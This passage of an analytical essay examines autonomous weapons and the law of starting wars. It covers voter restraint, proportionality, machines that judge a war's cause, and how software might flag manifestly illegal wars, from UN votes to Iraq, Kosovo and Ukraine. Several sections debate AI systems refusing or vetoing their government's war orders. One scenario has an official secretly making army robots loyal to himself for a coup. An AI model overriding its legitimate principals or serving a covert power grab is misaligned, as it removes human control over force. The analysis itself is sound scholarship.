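An older and more familiar argument concerns voters. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, trace it through several writers before criticizing it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey held that the sight of soldiers coming home in body bags is one of the greatest restraints on military action. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued that leaders of democracies who want a war have to persuade the public that few of their own citizens will die. Robot soldiers would make it easier for leaders to promise this and for the public to believe it.

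Austria raised the same concern at a UN meeting of experts in 2014, saying that risking soldiers' lives "makes States think twice" about armed conflict. Amoroso (2017), an international lawyer, quotes this statement in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons*. Amoroso expects that if fewer soldiers die, the public will pay less attention and parliaments will loosen their control over the government's war powers.

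Amoroso answers two objections. The first is that a war's legality depends on matters such as self-defense or Security Council approval, not on the choice of weapon. He agrees, but he thinks the law on keeping the peace should also guide states away from policies that make illegal wars more likely. The second is that remotely piloted drones have already taken attackers out of danger. He replies that these drones need a great deal of satellite bandwidth and a constant link to their operators, which an enemy can jam. Autonomous weapons avoid these limits, so a state could use them for a large invasion and not just for occasional strikes.

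All of this counts against autonomous weapons in general, since a drone that judged whether a war was just would spare its owner's soldiers as much as a conduct-only drone does. It becomes an objection to the conduct-only design in particular only if one adds that something else must restrain leaders if voters stop doing so because no soldiers die, and that a conduct-only system will not restrain them.

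Blanchard and Taddeo think critics are relying on the wrong principles. In the just war tradition, war must be a last resort, so leaders must first consider whether other means could settle the matter. A leader who has robots has the same duty as one who has soldiers. If he ignores it because war has become easier, he, not the weapon, has broken the principle. Nor can anyone work out whether making war easier will do more harm overall, because that would require adding up the harm from a series of future wars, each of which affects the next. They also think such weapons would change what war is, so comparing the number of wars before and after their introduction would mean comparing different things.

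These are fair criticisms of how some writers have used just war principles. They do much less damage to the argument about voters, which is a prediction about how leaders will behave. Blanchard and Taddeo do not claim that autonomous weapons are acceptable, and they say the outcome critics fear may still happen. If it does, it will make little difference to the country under attack whether philosophers blame the weapon or the leader who was tempted to use it.

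### When defending with machines does more harm than good

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, denies that autonomous weapons, which might tempt aggressors by making war easier to wage, would at least help their victims. She argues that a state which has done nothing wrong may be forbidden to defend itself if it plans to do so with such weapons.

Her argument relies on the proportionality rule for starting wars (jus ad bellum), which is separate from the proportionality rule for attacks. It forbids a war whose expected harm outweighs its expected good. A government may count only good that belongs to the just cause, such as keeping the country's independence, and not the jobs a war creates, but it must count all foreseeable harm, including harm to uninvolved countries.

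Roff imagines that State A threatens State D without any justification, and that D would send only machines to stop it. At first sight D's choice is easy, since the harm falls on the aggressor and D loses nothing but equipment. She thinks this is an illusion that comes from looking at one round of fighting. If the machines fail, D will have to send soldiers or give up, and what the machines did in the first round affects how bad the second will be. She therefore adds up the good (b) and the harm (h) over every round, and the war is proportionate only if the total is not negative:

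P = (b₁ − h₁) + (b₂ − h₂) + … ≥ 0

Invented figures show how a good first round can lead to a bad total.

| D's choice | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend with machines | 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 − 12 = −10 | −4 |
| Defend with soldiers | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 2 |

Roff gives two reasons to expect something like the first row. The first is that the weapons would provoke hatred. American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia helped armed groups recruit, and the groups called the drones cowardly. Fully autonomous weapons might cause even more anger, because using them would imply that the enemy's life is not worth risking a soldier for. Wars between sides that hate each other tend to last until one is beaten. The second reason is that Roff expects an arms race, in which other states buy the same weapons and find it easier to fight. She concludes that a threatened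 state must be willing to risk its own people before it turns to machines. She admits that this looks perverse and that her argument is conjectural.

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, rejects both reasons. He argues that soldiers resent any disadvantage, whether in numbers, terrain, tactics or technology, and that justice does not require a defender to protect its attacker's feelings. He also expects the arms race to be limited to large, stable democracies, whose extensive oversight will limit abuse. This second reply is hard to accept. In May 2014, two months after Russia annexed Crimea, its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, said that war robots were necessary "so that our boys do not die", a remark Roff quotes at the start of her article.

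Roff's evidence about hatred is also too thin to support her conclusion. The drone strikes she cites were part of a campaign against armed groups in countries that had not invaded the United States. According to research she cites, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, while about two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. She fears that robots would make wars between states more like civil wars. They might, but an invading army that loses men every day to machines it cannot hurt could also decide to go home. D also has to consider what would happen to its people if it gave in.

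Only governments that care about proportionality would follow Roff's rule, and a government planning a war of aggression probably does not care about it. A rule that takes autonomous weapons away from scrupulous defenders and leaves them with aggressors would make the problem worse.

### An argument that robot armies favor peace

In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović reaches the opposite conclusion about the same technology. He thinks critics share a hidden assumption that killer robots would actually kill people.

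He expects all the major powers to get such robots, because much of the underlying research is public and spies will steal the rest. He thinks a war between two of these powers would then be fought between machines and achieve very little. Smaller states would not have the robots for some time, but they would know how badly outmatched they were and would be insane to fight. Fewer people would die in either case.

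One objection is that such systems would let a powerful state take over a weak one. Arandjelović accepts that an occupation without armed resistance is undesirable, but points out that the weaker state would have lost a war anyway, and many people would have died first. He adds that such takeovers are unlikely to become common because states worry about their international reputation.

This answer concedes most of the objection, which is that robots would help aggressors win. It assumes aggressors would win so easily that nobody would resist. Counting only battlefield deaths leaves out what people lose under foreign rule, as well as anyone the occupiers later imprison or kill. States already worry about their reputations and have invaded their neighbors anyway.

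The claim about machines fighting machines is also doubtful, because such a battle would achieve a good deal. When one side has destroyed the other's robots, its own robots can move on to the cities, and the losing government must either send people to fight them or surrender, as in Roff's second round. Arandjelović may be right that some hopeless wars would not happen, but this depends on both governments agreeing beforehand on who would win. Governments that go to war often disagree about that, and nobody has much experience of judging the strength of a robot army.

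### Clean wars and weak resistance

The last version of the objection applies only to systems that follow the rules of conduct. A war in which drones avoid schools and hospitals may cause less outrage. Fewer people may protest in the invading country, foreign governments may impose milder sanctions, and people in the occupied towns may decide to tolerate the new authorities.

Similar worries predate AI. Blanchard and Taddeo quote Ian Clark, a scholar of international relations, on the long-standing view that humane warfare is "subversive of the goal of reducing the incidence of war". They also cite Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, who describes how Western planners in the 1990s hoped for quick, effective wars with few casualties, which would let leaders go on using war as an ordinary instrument of policy.

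Western experience since then suggests that a war can be "clean" for the attacker's voters, because few of their own soldiers die, without being clean for civilians where it is fought. In 1999 NATO planes bombed Serbian forces from high altitude to keep the pilots safe, and in Walzer's view this shifted too much of the risk onto civilians. A drone has no pilot to protect, so it can fly low and take a second look. A conduct-only system might therefore let an aggressor fight a war that is clean in both senses.

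Even so, it would be monstrous to want an invader's drones to bomb schools so that the world gets angrier with him. If the rules of conduct make an unjust war easier to tolerate, that is a reason to add some other restraint, not to build machines that break the rules.

The rules would also make it harder for aggressors to use terror, which invaders have often relied on to hold what they conquered. In the Second World War, German forces in occupied Europe shot hostages and burned villages to discourage resistance. A conduct-only system would refuse to do either. An aggressor would have to find people willing to do it, and those people could refuse too. Conduct-only systems would therefore restore part of the restraint lost when machines replace soldiers, in the situations where victims need it most.

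How much this helps depends on whether the aggressor can change the software. McMahan describes a situation in which an aggressor would want to. If robots recognize fighters by certain signs, enemy soldiers will get rid of the signs. Human soldiers in that position might start to kill indiscriminately, which gives the enemy a reason not to provoke them. Robots programmed to spare anyone who looks like a civilian would stop firing. They would be useless until someone reprogrammed them, and then, McMahan says, they would no longer discriminate as their makers had promised. An occupier facing guerrillas in ordinary clothes would be under pressure every day to reprogram its robots. A supplier could lock the rules so the customer can't edit them, but a government with good engineers may get around the lock.

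Some conquests also require no atrocities, so machines that refuse to commit them would protect people's lives much better than they would protect their country from conquest. Russia took control of Crimea in 2014 with very little shooting, and machines that obeyed the rules of conduct but left the decision for war to governments could have carried out almost all of that operation.

### Machines that judge the cause

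If the problem is that conduct-only systems never consider why they are fighting, the most direct remedy is to make them consider it. Ryan Tonkens went further in a 2013 article, *Should Autonomous Robots Be Pacifists?* He argued that people should not program robots to kill human beings on purpose or to take part in war, partly because people themselves ought to be pacifists.

A pacifist robot is easy to specify and test, but it does not judge causes any more than a conduct-only robot does. In 1990 it would have refused to fight for either Iraq or Kuwait. Anyone who thinks Kuwait was entitled to defend itself needs a machine that can distinguish Kuwait's cause from Iraq's, as a cause-judging system is supposed to do.

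Revisionists have a principled reason to want a military AI that considers whether a war is just. If it is wrong to kill the people in a barracks because their cause is just, a machine that examines only the target and its surroundings cannot distinguish the people it may kill from those it may not. It would also need information about the war because, as McMahan puts it, "there are no sensors that can detect moral liability to attack."

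Machines might also escape some human failings. A drone does not fear prison or its comrades' contempt, so it needs no courage to refuse an order. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defends autonomous weapons as a way of enforcing law in general. He thinks that people are too biased and weak-willed to administer law properly and that robots could become "unbiased engines of legal purpose". Phillips suggests that an impartial AI might notice peaceful alternatives that people overlook, and so rarely begin or join hostilities.

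Impartiality alone would not make a machine's refusals reliable. McMahan trusts a soldier's objection because the soldier has overcome a bias in favor of his own side. An unbiased machine has no such bias to overcome, so its refusal is only as reliable as its judgments are in general. In the earlier invented example, 30% of soldiers refuse an unjust war and 5% refuse a just one. If half of the wars governments order are unjust, about 86% of the soldiers' refusals are correct. A machine that judges 70% of both just and unjust wars correctly would refuse far more unjust wars than the soldiers do, but only 70% of its refusals would be correct. The other 30% would be refusals to fight just wars, including some wars of self-defense.

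The main objection to cause-judging systems is that they would give machines, or the companies that make them, a veto over national defense. McMahan discusses a similar problem with soldiers. Liberal and mostly peaceful states are the most likely to let soldiers refuse a war on grounds of conscience. Aggressive states are unlikely to allow this, so they would have a systematic advantage over their victims. The same would probably happen with machines, as the table shows.

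| | Defender's drones judge the cause | Defender's drones are conduct-only |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressor's drones judge the cause** | The invasion stalls unless the aggressor's system makes a mistake. The defense fails if the defender's system makes one | The invasion stalls unless the aggressor's system makes a mistake. The defense works in any case |
| **Aggressor's drones are conduct-only** | The invasion goes ahead. The defense fails if the defender's system makes a mistake | The invasion goes ahead and meets a defense |

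A state that expects to be attacked is safer with conduct-only drones, whatever its neighbor has bought. The benefit of a cause-judging system goes to the countries its owner might invade. A peaceful state could still want one to reassure its neighbors or restrain its own future leaders. But an aggressor has good reason to avoid it, so the design would restrain likely aggressors only if a treaty or the suppliers imposed it on every state.

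In the case of soldiers, McMahan answers that some democracies have already tried forms of conscientious objection without obvious harm. He adds that a century ago, the duty to refuse patently unlawful orders would have seemed certain to paralyze an army, but it has not done so. He also says the reformers only want soldiers to have *permission* to refuse to fight in an unlawful war, which is much weaker than a duty.

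Neither answer works well for machines. An army can give a few objectors other work, but it can't do that with an entire fleet that runs on the same model. Giving a drone permission to refuse has no effect, because its designers must decide in advance whether it will refuse.

Letting a machine veto a war also raises the question of who has the right to decide. By tradition, only a proper authority may take a country into war, and Phillips doubts that a machine acting without any human decision could meet this requirement. He is writing about machines that start fighting, but a machine that refuses to fight while enemy tanks are crossing the border also makes a decision about war for the whole country.

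One of Forethought's scenarios suggests how the power to stop an army could be misused. The head of a government AI project secretly makes the army's robots loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the project head orders the robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, promising a more rational form of government. The president may well have been about to start an unjust war, but a person who can secretly stop an army for a good reason can also stop it, or turn it against its own government, for a bad one. A system that judges whether a war is just would at least have to apply published standards and be open to inspection by someone other than its maker.

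Letting military AI veto a war is least dangerous when it is clearest which side is the aggressor. If Iraq and Kuwait had both had such drones in August 1990, a veto limited to cases as clear as Iraq's invasion would have grounded Iraq's drones and left Kuwait's flying.

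## How a system could recognise a manifestly illegal war

A veto that grounds Iraq's drones but not Kuwait's works only if software can tell the two countries' wars apart. Designers have to decide how clearly illegal a war must be before the system flags it and, separately, whose verdict the system relies on. They could have the software assess legality itself but flag only extreme cases, or have it wait for a United Nations resolution and act on any that passes.

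### Vitoria's rule

Vitoria, whose views on royal councils Estlund borrowed, also set an early threshold for soldiers. In *The Second Relectio*, he argued that senators and members of the king's council must examine the cause of a war, because they can prevent an unjust one and share the guilt if they neglect to. He did not require this of ordinary subjects, because they could not stop the war and a king cannot explain every act of state to everyone. It is enough for them that the war follows public deliberation and comes from public authority, "unless the contrary be quite certain".

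Vitoria held that a subject who is convinced a war is unjust must not fight in it, even if his prince commands him to, because nobody can authorize the killing of innocent people. The subject could not escape this duty by refusing to look, because the signs of injustice could be so plain that ignorance was no excuse. Otherwise, Vitoria argued, even the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders would be excused.

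Vitoria treated mere doubt differently. Another theologian, Adrian, had argued that a subject who doubts the cause must stay at home or risk mortal sin. Vitoria replied that subjects who stay at home whenever in doubt may hand their country to the enemy, which is worse than fighting in a doubtful war. He compared them to a lictor, the Roman officer who had to carry out a judge's decree whether or not he thought it just.

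Only part of this rule suits a machine. Vitoria held that a sincere conviction binds a person even when it is mistaken, but nobody has a reason to give a program's mistaken conclusions the same respect. The part about plain signs suits a machine better because it depends on evidence rather than conscience. Vitoria also excused ordinary soldiers because one soldier cannot stop a war. A company whose software flies half an air force might be able to, so by his reasoning its engineers are closer to the king's councillors than to privates.

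Colonel Dan Zupan, quoted in McMahan's *The Prevention of Unjust Wars* (2013), thinks that a soldier probably shouldn't fight if he knows his side is unjust, but that knowing this is something he "literally cannot do". McMahan disagrees. He thinks that governments sometimes cannot conceal the facts that matter, and that in those cases no secret file could change the verdict. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 seems to be such a case. The threshold has to pick out wars of that kind without also catching wars in which soldiers cannot know whether their side is unjust.

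### What makes a violation manifest

Modern law has a more precise threshold. In 2010 the member states of the International Criminal Court agreed in Kampala, Uganda, on the definition of aggression in Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute. *The crime of aggression* (Review Conference of the Rome Statute, 2010) contains the definition and its notes. A judge must first find an act of aggression, such as an invasion, a bombardment, a blockade or an annexation by force, and then find that the act was, "by its character, gravity and scale", a manifest violation of the UN Charter.

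The resolution does not define character, gravity or scale, so the examples for those words in the table are plausible readings, not settled law.

| Words in the definition | What they exclude | Example of an excluded case |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force by one state against another | Civil wars, sanctions and threats that nobody carries out | A government bombs rebels in its own country |
| Violation of the Charter | Lawful self-defense, force that the Security Council has authorized, and wars that break only domestic law | A president defends an ally under attack without asking the legislature |
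| Character | Force of a kind that may have a lawful purpose | Commandos rescue their own citizens from a foreign airport |
| Gravity | Force with minor consequences | A shell lands in an empty field across the border |
| Scale | Small or brief operations | A patrol crosses a border for an hour |
| Manifest | Violations that competent lawyers can reasonably dispute | A state strikes an army that is massing on its border |

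No single component is enough. *The Advocate*, a Canadian legal magazine, went further in a 2022 article and read the definition as requiring an obvious violation in all three respects. But the resolution's wording leaves room for a war that is extreme in two respects and milder in the third. This matters for nearly bloodless conquests such as Russia's seizure of Crimea. A designer who wants a system to recognise them should not let a low death toll rule them out, because losing a province is a grave consequence even if few people die.

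The resolution also makes "manifest" an objective standard. Prosecutors must prove that a leader knew the facts that made the war illegal, but not that the leader thought about the law. Kreß and von Holtzendorff (2010), in *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression*, admit that this may look harsh, but answer that "manifest" already keeps uses of force in the legal "grey area" out of the crime, so a leader in a truly disputed case needs no defense based on a mistake about the law. An objective standard is also convenient for software, because Article 8 bis requires it to judge only the war, without the assessment of leaders' sincerity that Estlund's honest-mistake condition would require.

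A criminal court, though, judges a war after the fact, and judges applying the resolution must consider the war's consequences. There are hardly any on the first morning of an invasion, so a flagging system would have to estimate gravity and scale from the plan: how many troops are crossing the border, how far they mean to go, and whether they intend to stay. Planning software would have that information, but a drone with orders to bomb one bridge probably would not.

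In *Reforming Military Obedience*, legal adviser Ellen Nohle proposes a lower threshold for human soldiers. American soldiers could refuse any order that they "honestly and reasonably believe" exceeds the legal powers of the person who gives it, including orders that breach the ban on aggression or bypass a required collective decision. This standard may be right for soldiers but too low for machines, because false alarms would add up across a fleet that runs on one model.

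### Verdicts from international bodies

The International Criminal Court cannot rule in time. *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2019), a handbook for governments by Liechtenstein's UN mission and three institutes, explains that the court cannot try nationals of non-members for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case, and that members may opt out. The United States, Russia, China and India are not members. Without a referral, the prosecutor must also give the Council up to six months to decide whether there was an act of aggression.

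The Security Council can condemn an invasion within hours. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a finding to protect themselves or their friends. If the Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can meet in an emergency session, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions on war are only recommendations, but a flagging system needs information, not a binding order. A more serious weakness is that governments often vote for diplomatic reasons and can put pressure on one another.

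The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has the most careful procedure and is the easiest to block. It can rule on a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and an aggressor can refuse. UN bodies can also ask it for an advisory opinion, which McMahan notes is influential though not binding. These opinions usually take many months.

Software that reads UN resolutions to identify illegal wars cannot rely on searching for the word "aggression". Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was one of the clearest cases of the past half-century, but Security Council Resolution 660, which condemned it, does not contain the word. The resolution describes the invasion as a breach of international peace and security.

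An invader cannot easily fake a UN vote, since the record is public, but it can stop the news from reaching the software. If drones keep flying when no update arrives, the invader will cut the connection. If they stop flying, an enemy will jam the signal to ground a defender's fleet. A compromise would be to send signed updates to headquarters and let each one remain valid for several weeks, because jamming a headquarters for that long is difficult. But an invader would then have several weeks before a missing update had any effect, and some wars end sooner than that.

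### A vote of the legislature

A domestic test, such as the recorded vote that the argument from democratic authority suggests, is quicker to check. But it would miss a popular war that is flagrantly illegal, because a vote doesn't establish whether international law permits the war.

Vitoria would have accepted public deliberation as good evidence for an ordinary soldier. But he also required the king to hear out opponents of the war and to consult people who spoke freely. A ruler who controls the legislature can make it vote for war without deliberating. Software could not detect this by treating unanimous votes as suspicious, because the US Senate voted 82–0 for war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. An elected leader can also avoid a vote by calling an invasion a limited operation. And a divided legislature may delay help to an ally whose cities are already under attack.

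### McMahan's court

McMahan objects that soldiers currently have no impartial and authoritative source of judgment about their wars. He proposes a new court whose only task would be to judge whether a war is unjust. A congress of lawyers, philosophers, former judges and retired officers would first write a short code of rules on starting and continuing wars. Judges from different countries and religions would apply the code and step aside in cases involving their own state. A permanent staff of regional experts would follow events worldwide so that the court could begin a case without waiting for a request.

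McMahan would prefer an official court but thinks states would not consent to one in the near future, so for now he proposes an unofficial body with no power to punish. It would have to earn its authority through rulings that later proved correct. He notes that Americans argued fiercely about the Vietnam War while it lasted, but people now generally agree it was unjust. A court that reached such conclusions early and gave good reasons for them might eventually persuade soldiers to trust it over their own governments.

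The court would have to rule during a war or even before it, which McMahan admits creates a dilemma. A hasty ruling is less reliable, but a slow one gives the invader time to win, and the invader could ask for more time to prepare its case. McMahan also wants the court to deliberate in public, so a government could not show it confidential intelligence. He thinks the judges' impartiality would usually make up for what they didn't know. That seems right for wars with no plausible justification, but doubtful when a state strikes first because of an intercepted message.

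His most useful idea for a flagging system is to treat the size of the majority as a measure of certainty. Suppose the court has 15 judges and a system flags a war only if at least 13 of them call it unjust. In a difficult case, where each judge independently has an 80% chance of recognizing an unjust war, 13 or more would do so only about 40% of the time. In a plain case, where the chance is 98%, they would do so 99.7% of the time. Real judges influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, with a high voting requirement, the system would flag plain cases but not most of the difficult ones, which is the purpose of requiring that a war be "manifestly" illegal.

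McMahan did not design the court for machines, and he fears that robots would undermine it by replacing the soldiers it is meant to persuade. He also notes that nobody had proposed a way to make robots usable only in just wars. But his court suggests one, since its rulings could go straight to the software, which would act on them more reliably than frightened conscripts would.

That would turn an advisory court into one that can disarm countries. McMahan rejected punishment partly because some rulings would be wrong, and a wrong ruling that grounded a defender's air force would do far more harm than one that confused some soldiers. Governments that could safely ignore a panel of scholars would start to threaten, bribe and spy on its members once it had this power. *Epistemic Authority, Sovereignty, and Selective Conscientious Objection* (2018) recommends making the court more acceptable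 to states by letting leaders help to appoint the judges and by making it part of the International Criminal Court. Democracies might find such a court fairer, but likely aggressors would also gain some influence over it.

### The system's own reading of public facts

A system that judges for itself need not wait for anyone. To stay within the "manifest" threshold, it should have a much narrower task than a cause-judging system. The designers could limit it to four questions:

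1. Is one state using large-scale force on another state's territory?
2. Has the Security Council authorized it?
3. Did the other state's recognized government consent?
4. Is the attacker answering an armed attack, or can it offer any other legal ground that independent lawyers took seriously before the crisis?

The system would accept the attacker's account of the facts unless the public record plainly contradicted it. It would flag the war only if the answer to the first question was yes and the answer to each of the others was clearly no.

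When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it said a new revolutionary government there had asked for its help. But Kuwait's recognized government had fled to Saudi Arabia and was asking the world for help against Iraq, and within a week Iraq announced it was annexing the country. Iraq also complained that Kuwait was pumping too much oil, but even if that was true, it was not an armed attack.

McMahan also thinks a war is suspect if it takes place in a distant country that poses no military threat, against forces that much of the population supports. These signs may prompt a soldier to think harder, but a machine that relied on them would misjudge some lawful wars. American troops who went to free Kuwait were fighting in a distant country that could not attack the United States, but they were there lawfully because they were defending another state.

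Outsiders cannot delay this kind of verdict, but it can still be corrupted. The government can filter the news that the system receives, an enemy can plant forgeries, and the supplier can adjust the model to favor its customer. Narrow questions, such as whether troops are in a neighboring country, reduce the danger because it is harder to hide 150,000 troops there than to fake a border incident.

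### Four wars

The table applies the sources to the side that began each international campaign. Votes in favor come first, then votes against. The last two rows are predictions, because McMahan's court does not exist and no such software was running at the time.

| Source | Iraq invades Kuwait, 1990 | NATO bombs Yugoslavia over Kosovo, 1999 | US-led coalition invades Iraq, 2003 | Russia invades Ukraine, 2022 |
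|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Condemned the invasion on the first day, 14–0; Yemen did not vote | Rejected a draft demanding an end to the bombing, 3–12 | Never voted on the invasion; the US, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft | Russia vetoed a draft deploring the invasion, 11–1 with 3 abstentions |
| General Assembly | Condemned Iraq's abuses in occupied Kuwait in December | No vote on the bombing | No vote | Deplored Russia's aggression on the seventh day, 141–5 with 35 abstentions |
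| International Court of Justice | No case | Declined to order a halt and later found that it had no jurisdiction | No case | Ordered Russia to suspend its operations, 13–2, on 16 March |
| Legislature | No free vote | US Senate approved air strikes, 58–41; House tied, 213–213 | US House 296–133, US Senate 77–23, British House of Commons 412–149 | Upper house approved the use of troops abroad, 153–0 |
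| McMahan's court | Unjust, by a wide margin | Divided | Probably unjust, but divided | Unjust, by a wide margin |
| System's own reading | Manifestly illegal | Disputed, so no flag | Disputed, so no flag | Manifestly illegal |

None of these wars would have triggered a flag from every source. A system relying on the Security Council would have flagged Iraq's invasion of Kuwait but not Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because Russia, unlike Iraq, had a veto. A system relying on the General Assembly would have flagged the invasion of Ukraine only after a week, when Russian troops had already reached the outskirts of Kyiv. The order from the International Court of Justice is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ukraine had to bring its case under the treaty against genocide, and in 2024 the judges decided that they had no jurisdiction over its complaint about Russia's use of force.

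The legislative test performs worst. It passes Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had a unanimous vote behind it, and rejects the bombing over Kosovo, which the US House of Representatives failed to approve a month after it had begun. It rejects Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 only because Saddam Hussein did not stage a vote. It could also have blocked the war to free Kuwait, which the Security Council had authorized. The US Senate approved that war in January 1991 by 52 votes to 47, so three senators switching sides would have defeated it.

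Legality and justice diverged in Kosovo. Serbian forces were killing and expelling ethnic Albanians there, and NATO intervened without the Council's approval, although none of NATO's members had been attacked. An independent commission of experts concluded in 2000 that the campaign was illegal but legitimate. Some lawyers deny that it was illegal. In *The Illegality of ‘Genuine’ Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention*, Heller describes scholars who hold that a state may lawfully intervene without authorization if it really means to end mass atrocities, but he considers such interventions illegal.

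McMahan's court would apply a code based on morality, so it might approve a war that the law forbids. A machine should probably follow the law instead, because published rules are easier to inspect than a moral theory and rival states might conceivably accept them. The high threshold reduces the drawback of this choice, since a system that flags only manifest illegality would not flag a case like Kosovo.

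A war can also be lawful when it begins and become unjust later. McMahan gives the example of a state that achieves its just aim and then keeps fighting for something else. In 1991 the coalition stopped soon after it had freed Kuwait. If it had gone on to Baghdad to seize the oil fields, a verdict from August 1990 would not have covered the new aim, and its drones could not have relied on it. The system needs a new verdict whenever the aims of a war change, and McMahan's court would review its rulings for the same reason.

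### When every government has a legal opinion

Almost any government can find a lawyer to defend its war. If a system flags a war only when the law is beyond reasonable dispute, it may seem that an aggressor could create a dispute with just a legal memo, and that the system would therefore never flag anything.

A system should give no weight to the mere existence of the attacker's legal memo. "Manifest" is an objective standard, and Kreß and von Holtzendorff explain that a leader cannot escape liability by being mistaken about it. The memo may still contain a good argument, which the system should assess as a court would assess a defense lawyer's.

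The harder task is to tell a real legal dispute from a manufactured one. Designers could make this easier by listing the acceptable legal grounds for war in peacetime, before anyone knows which states they will help. The list would include self-defense, Security Council authorization and consent. It would also include grounds that lawyers dispute in good faith, such as intervention to stop a massacre, and a war based on one of those would not be manifestly illegal. The system would give no weight to a legal theory first put forward the week before an invasion.

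President Putin justified Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as self-defense, which is on any list of lawful grounds for war. He claimed to be acting partly on behalf of two breakaway regions there, but Russia had recognized them as states only three days earlier, and almost no other government had done so. If a state could recognize part of its neighbor as a new state and then invade to defend it, the ban on force would mean very little. The public record is enough to show that Russia's claim was self-defense in name only.

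The British case for invading Iraq in 2003 is much harder to dismiss. Britain argued that Iraq had broken the disarmament terms that ended the Gulf War, and that this revived the Security Council's 1990 authorization of force. Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, privately advised that a new resolution would be the safest course, but that a reasonable case existed without one. Ten days later he told Parliament that the invasion would be lawful. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior Foreign Office lawyer, resigned because she disagreed. The argument was weak because it let individual states decide when the Council's authorization was in force again, but it relied on real resolutions and some independent lawyers accepted it. A system with a high threshold for calling a war illegal would probably not have flagged the invasion.

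The objection is partly right. Good lawyers can keep some illegal wars below the threshold, and a government that reads the list in advance can shape its story to fit. Invented facts are more dangerous than invented legal arguments, because if leaders forge convincing evidence that a neighbor is about to attack, the system will accept a false account in which the war is lawful.

### Combining the sources

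A designer can reduce these weaknesses by requiring two sources to agree. The system might flag a war only if it judges the war manifestly illegal and either the Security Council or the General Assembly has condemned the use of force. An enemy with forged evidence would then have to fool the software and win a UN vote. This rule would have flagged Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the first day and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine on the seventh, but not NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

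A rule drawn up with four wars in mind will fit those four, so it needs to be tested on another. In October 1983 the United States invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada after a violent coup there. It vetoed a Security Council draft resolution criticising the invasion. The vote was 11–1 with three abstentions, the same count as in the later vote on Ukraine. The General Assembly then voted 108 to 9 to deplore the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law.

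The American government said, however, that Grenada's governor-general had asked for help, and lawyers argued about when he had asked and whether he had the authority to do so. A system that relied on the Assembly alone would have flagged the invasion. A system using the combined rule probably would not have, because consent is a recognized legal ground and the dispute about it was real. Most governments in the Assembly would call that a failure, but the United States would be unlikely to buy a system that had flagged Grenada. A designer who wants large powers to accept a system that flags any wars at all may have to let cases like this go unflagged.

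## What a system should do after it flags a war

A rule that required two sources to agree would have flagged Russia's invasion of Ukraine on the seventh day. Flagging a war does not stop it, so designers also have to decide what the system does next. It could keep a record, warn the operator, notify the legislature or an inspector, demand a second authorization, delay the order, refuse only offensive tasks, or refuse all work on the war. The later responses on this list restrain an aggressor more, but they do more damage if the flag is wrong and the country is lawfully defending itself.

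A system can have a higher threshold for stronger responses. It could make a record the morning the order arrives, based on its own reading of public facts. Before refusing to fight, it could also require that the United Nations has condemned the war.

### Records and warnings

The system stores a permanent record of the order, the name of the person who gave it, the government's stated legal ground and the reasons for the flag. The defense design by Blycha and colleagues already keeps a chain of entries showing who authorized an engagement and under which legal document, so recording a flag would need only a few more fields. Engineers can link the entries mathematically so that deleting one leaves a visible gap. They can also keep a second copy outside the defense ministry, perhaps with a court.

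The record is for later investigators and prosecutors, so nobody has to read it during the war. A dated entry showing that a leader had the relevant facts on his screen would help them prove that he knew the facts that made the war illegal. A state that is lawfully defending itself loses very little by keeping the record, though enemy spies would try to steal it.

An aggressor can switch off the recording or destroy the files, and the supplier may have no copy. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data. It proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of government AI use and classify them as federal records, which American officials may not destroy at will.

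A warning goes to the person using the system, who must read the reasons for the flag before continuing. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly lets a model carry out a request while openly disagreeing with it. A general planning an invasion might receive such a warning early enough to object, but a lieutenant scheduling fuel trucks can do little with it, because the law requires him to obey.

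Nohle's proposed reform would give the lieutenant a choice. She divides the legal limits on governments' use of force into rules that protect peace (such as the ban on aggression), democracy (such as the need for a collective decision) and human dignity. American soldiers may now refuse only orders that clearly breach the rules on dignity. Nohle would let them refuse an order that breaches any of these limits, and would have courts rule on disputed refusals. A written warning from the army's own software would help a soldier show that he honestly and reasonably believed the order was unlawful.

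Nohle expects people to object that this would weaken the army and civilian control over it. She answers that an effective army is valuable to society only while it acts lawfully. Soldiers also owe obedience to their commanders, not directly to the civilian government, so obedience serves democracy only if the commanders respect the limits the public has set. She cites research showing that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and that people tend to obey too readily even when no law makes them. That research is reassuring for a country that has to defend itself, but it also suggests that few soldiers would use the new right against an aggressor, whether or not a system warned them.

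A mistaken warning would make a defender somewhat hesitant and might lower morale. A government that wanted to get rid of the warnings could mute them or let officers click through so many that they stop reading them.

### Telling someone outside the chain of command

The people who receive a warning work for the government that ordered the war. Forethought therefore suggests that software should automatically report suspicious AI behavior to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the secret American one that reviews intelligence surveillance. For a flagged war, this would require a secure line to a few legislators or an inspector with security clearance. The notice could name the country concerned and give the reasons for the flag but omit the battle plan, so that a leak would do less harm to a lawful defender preparing a counterattack.

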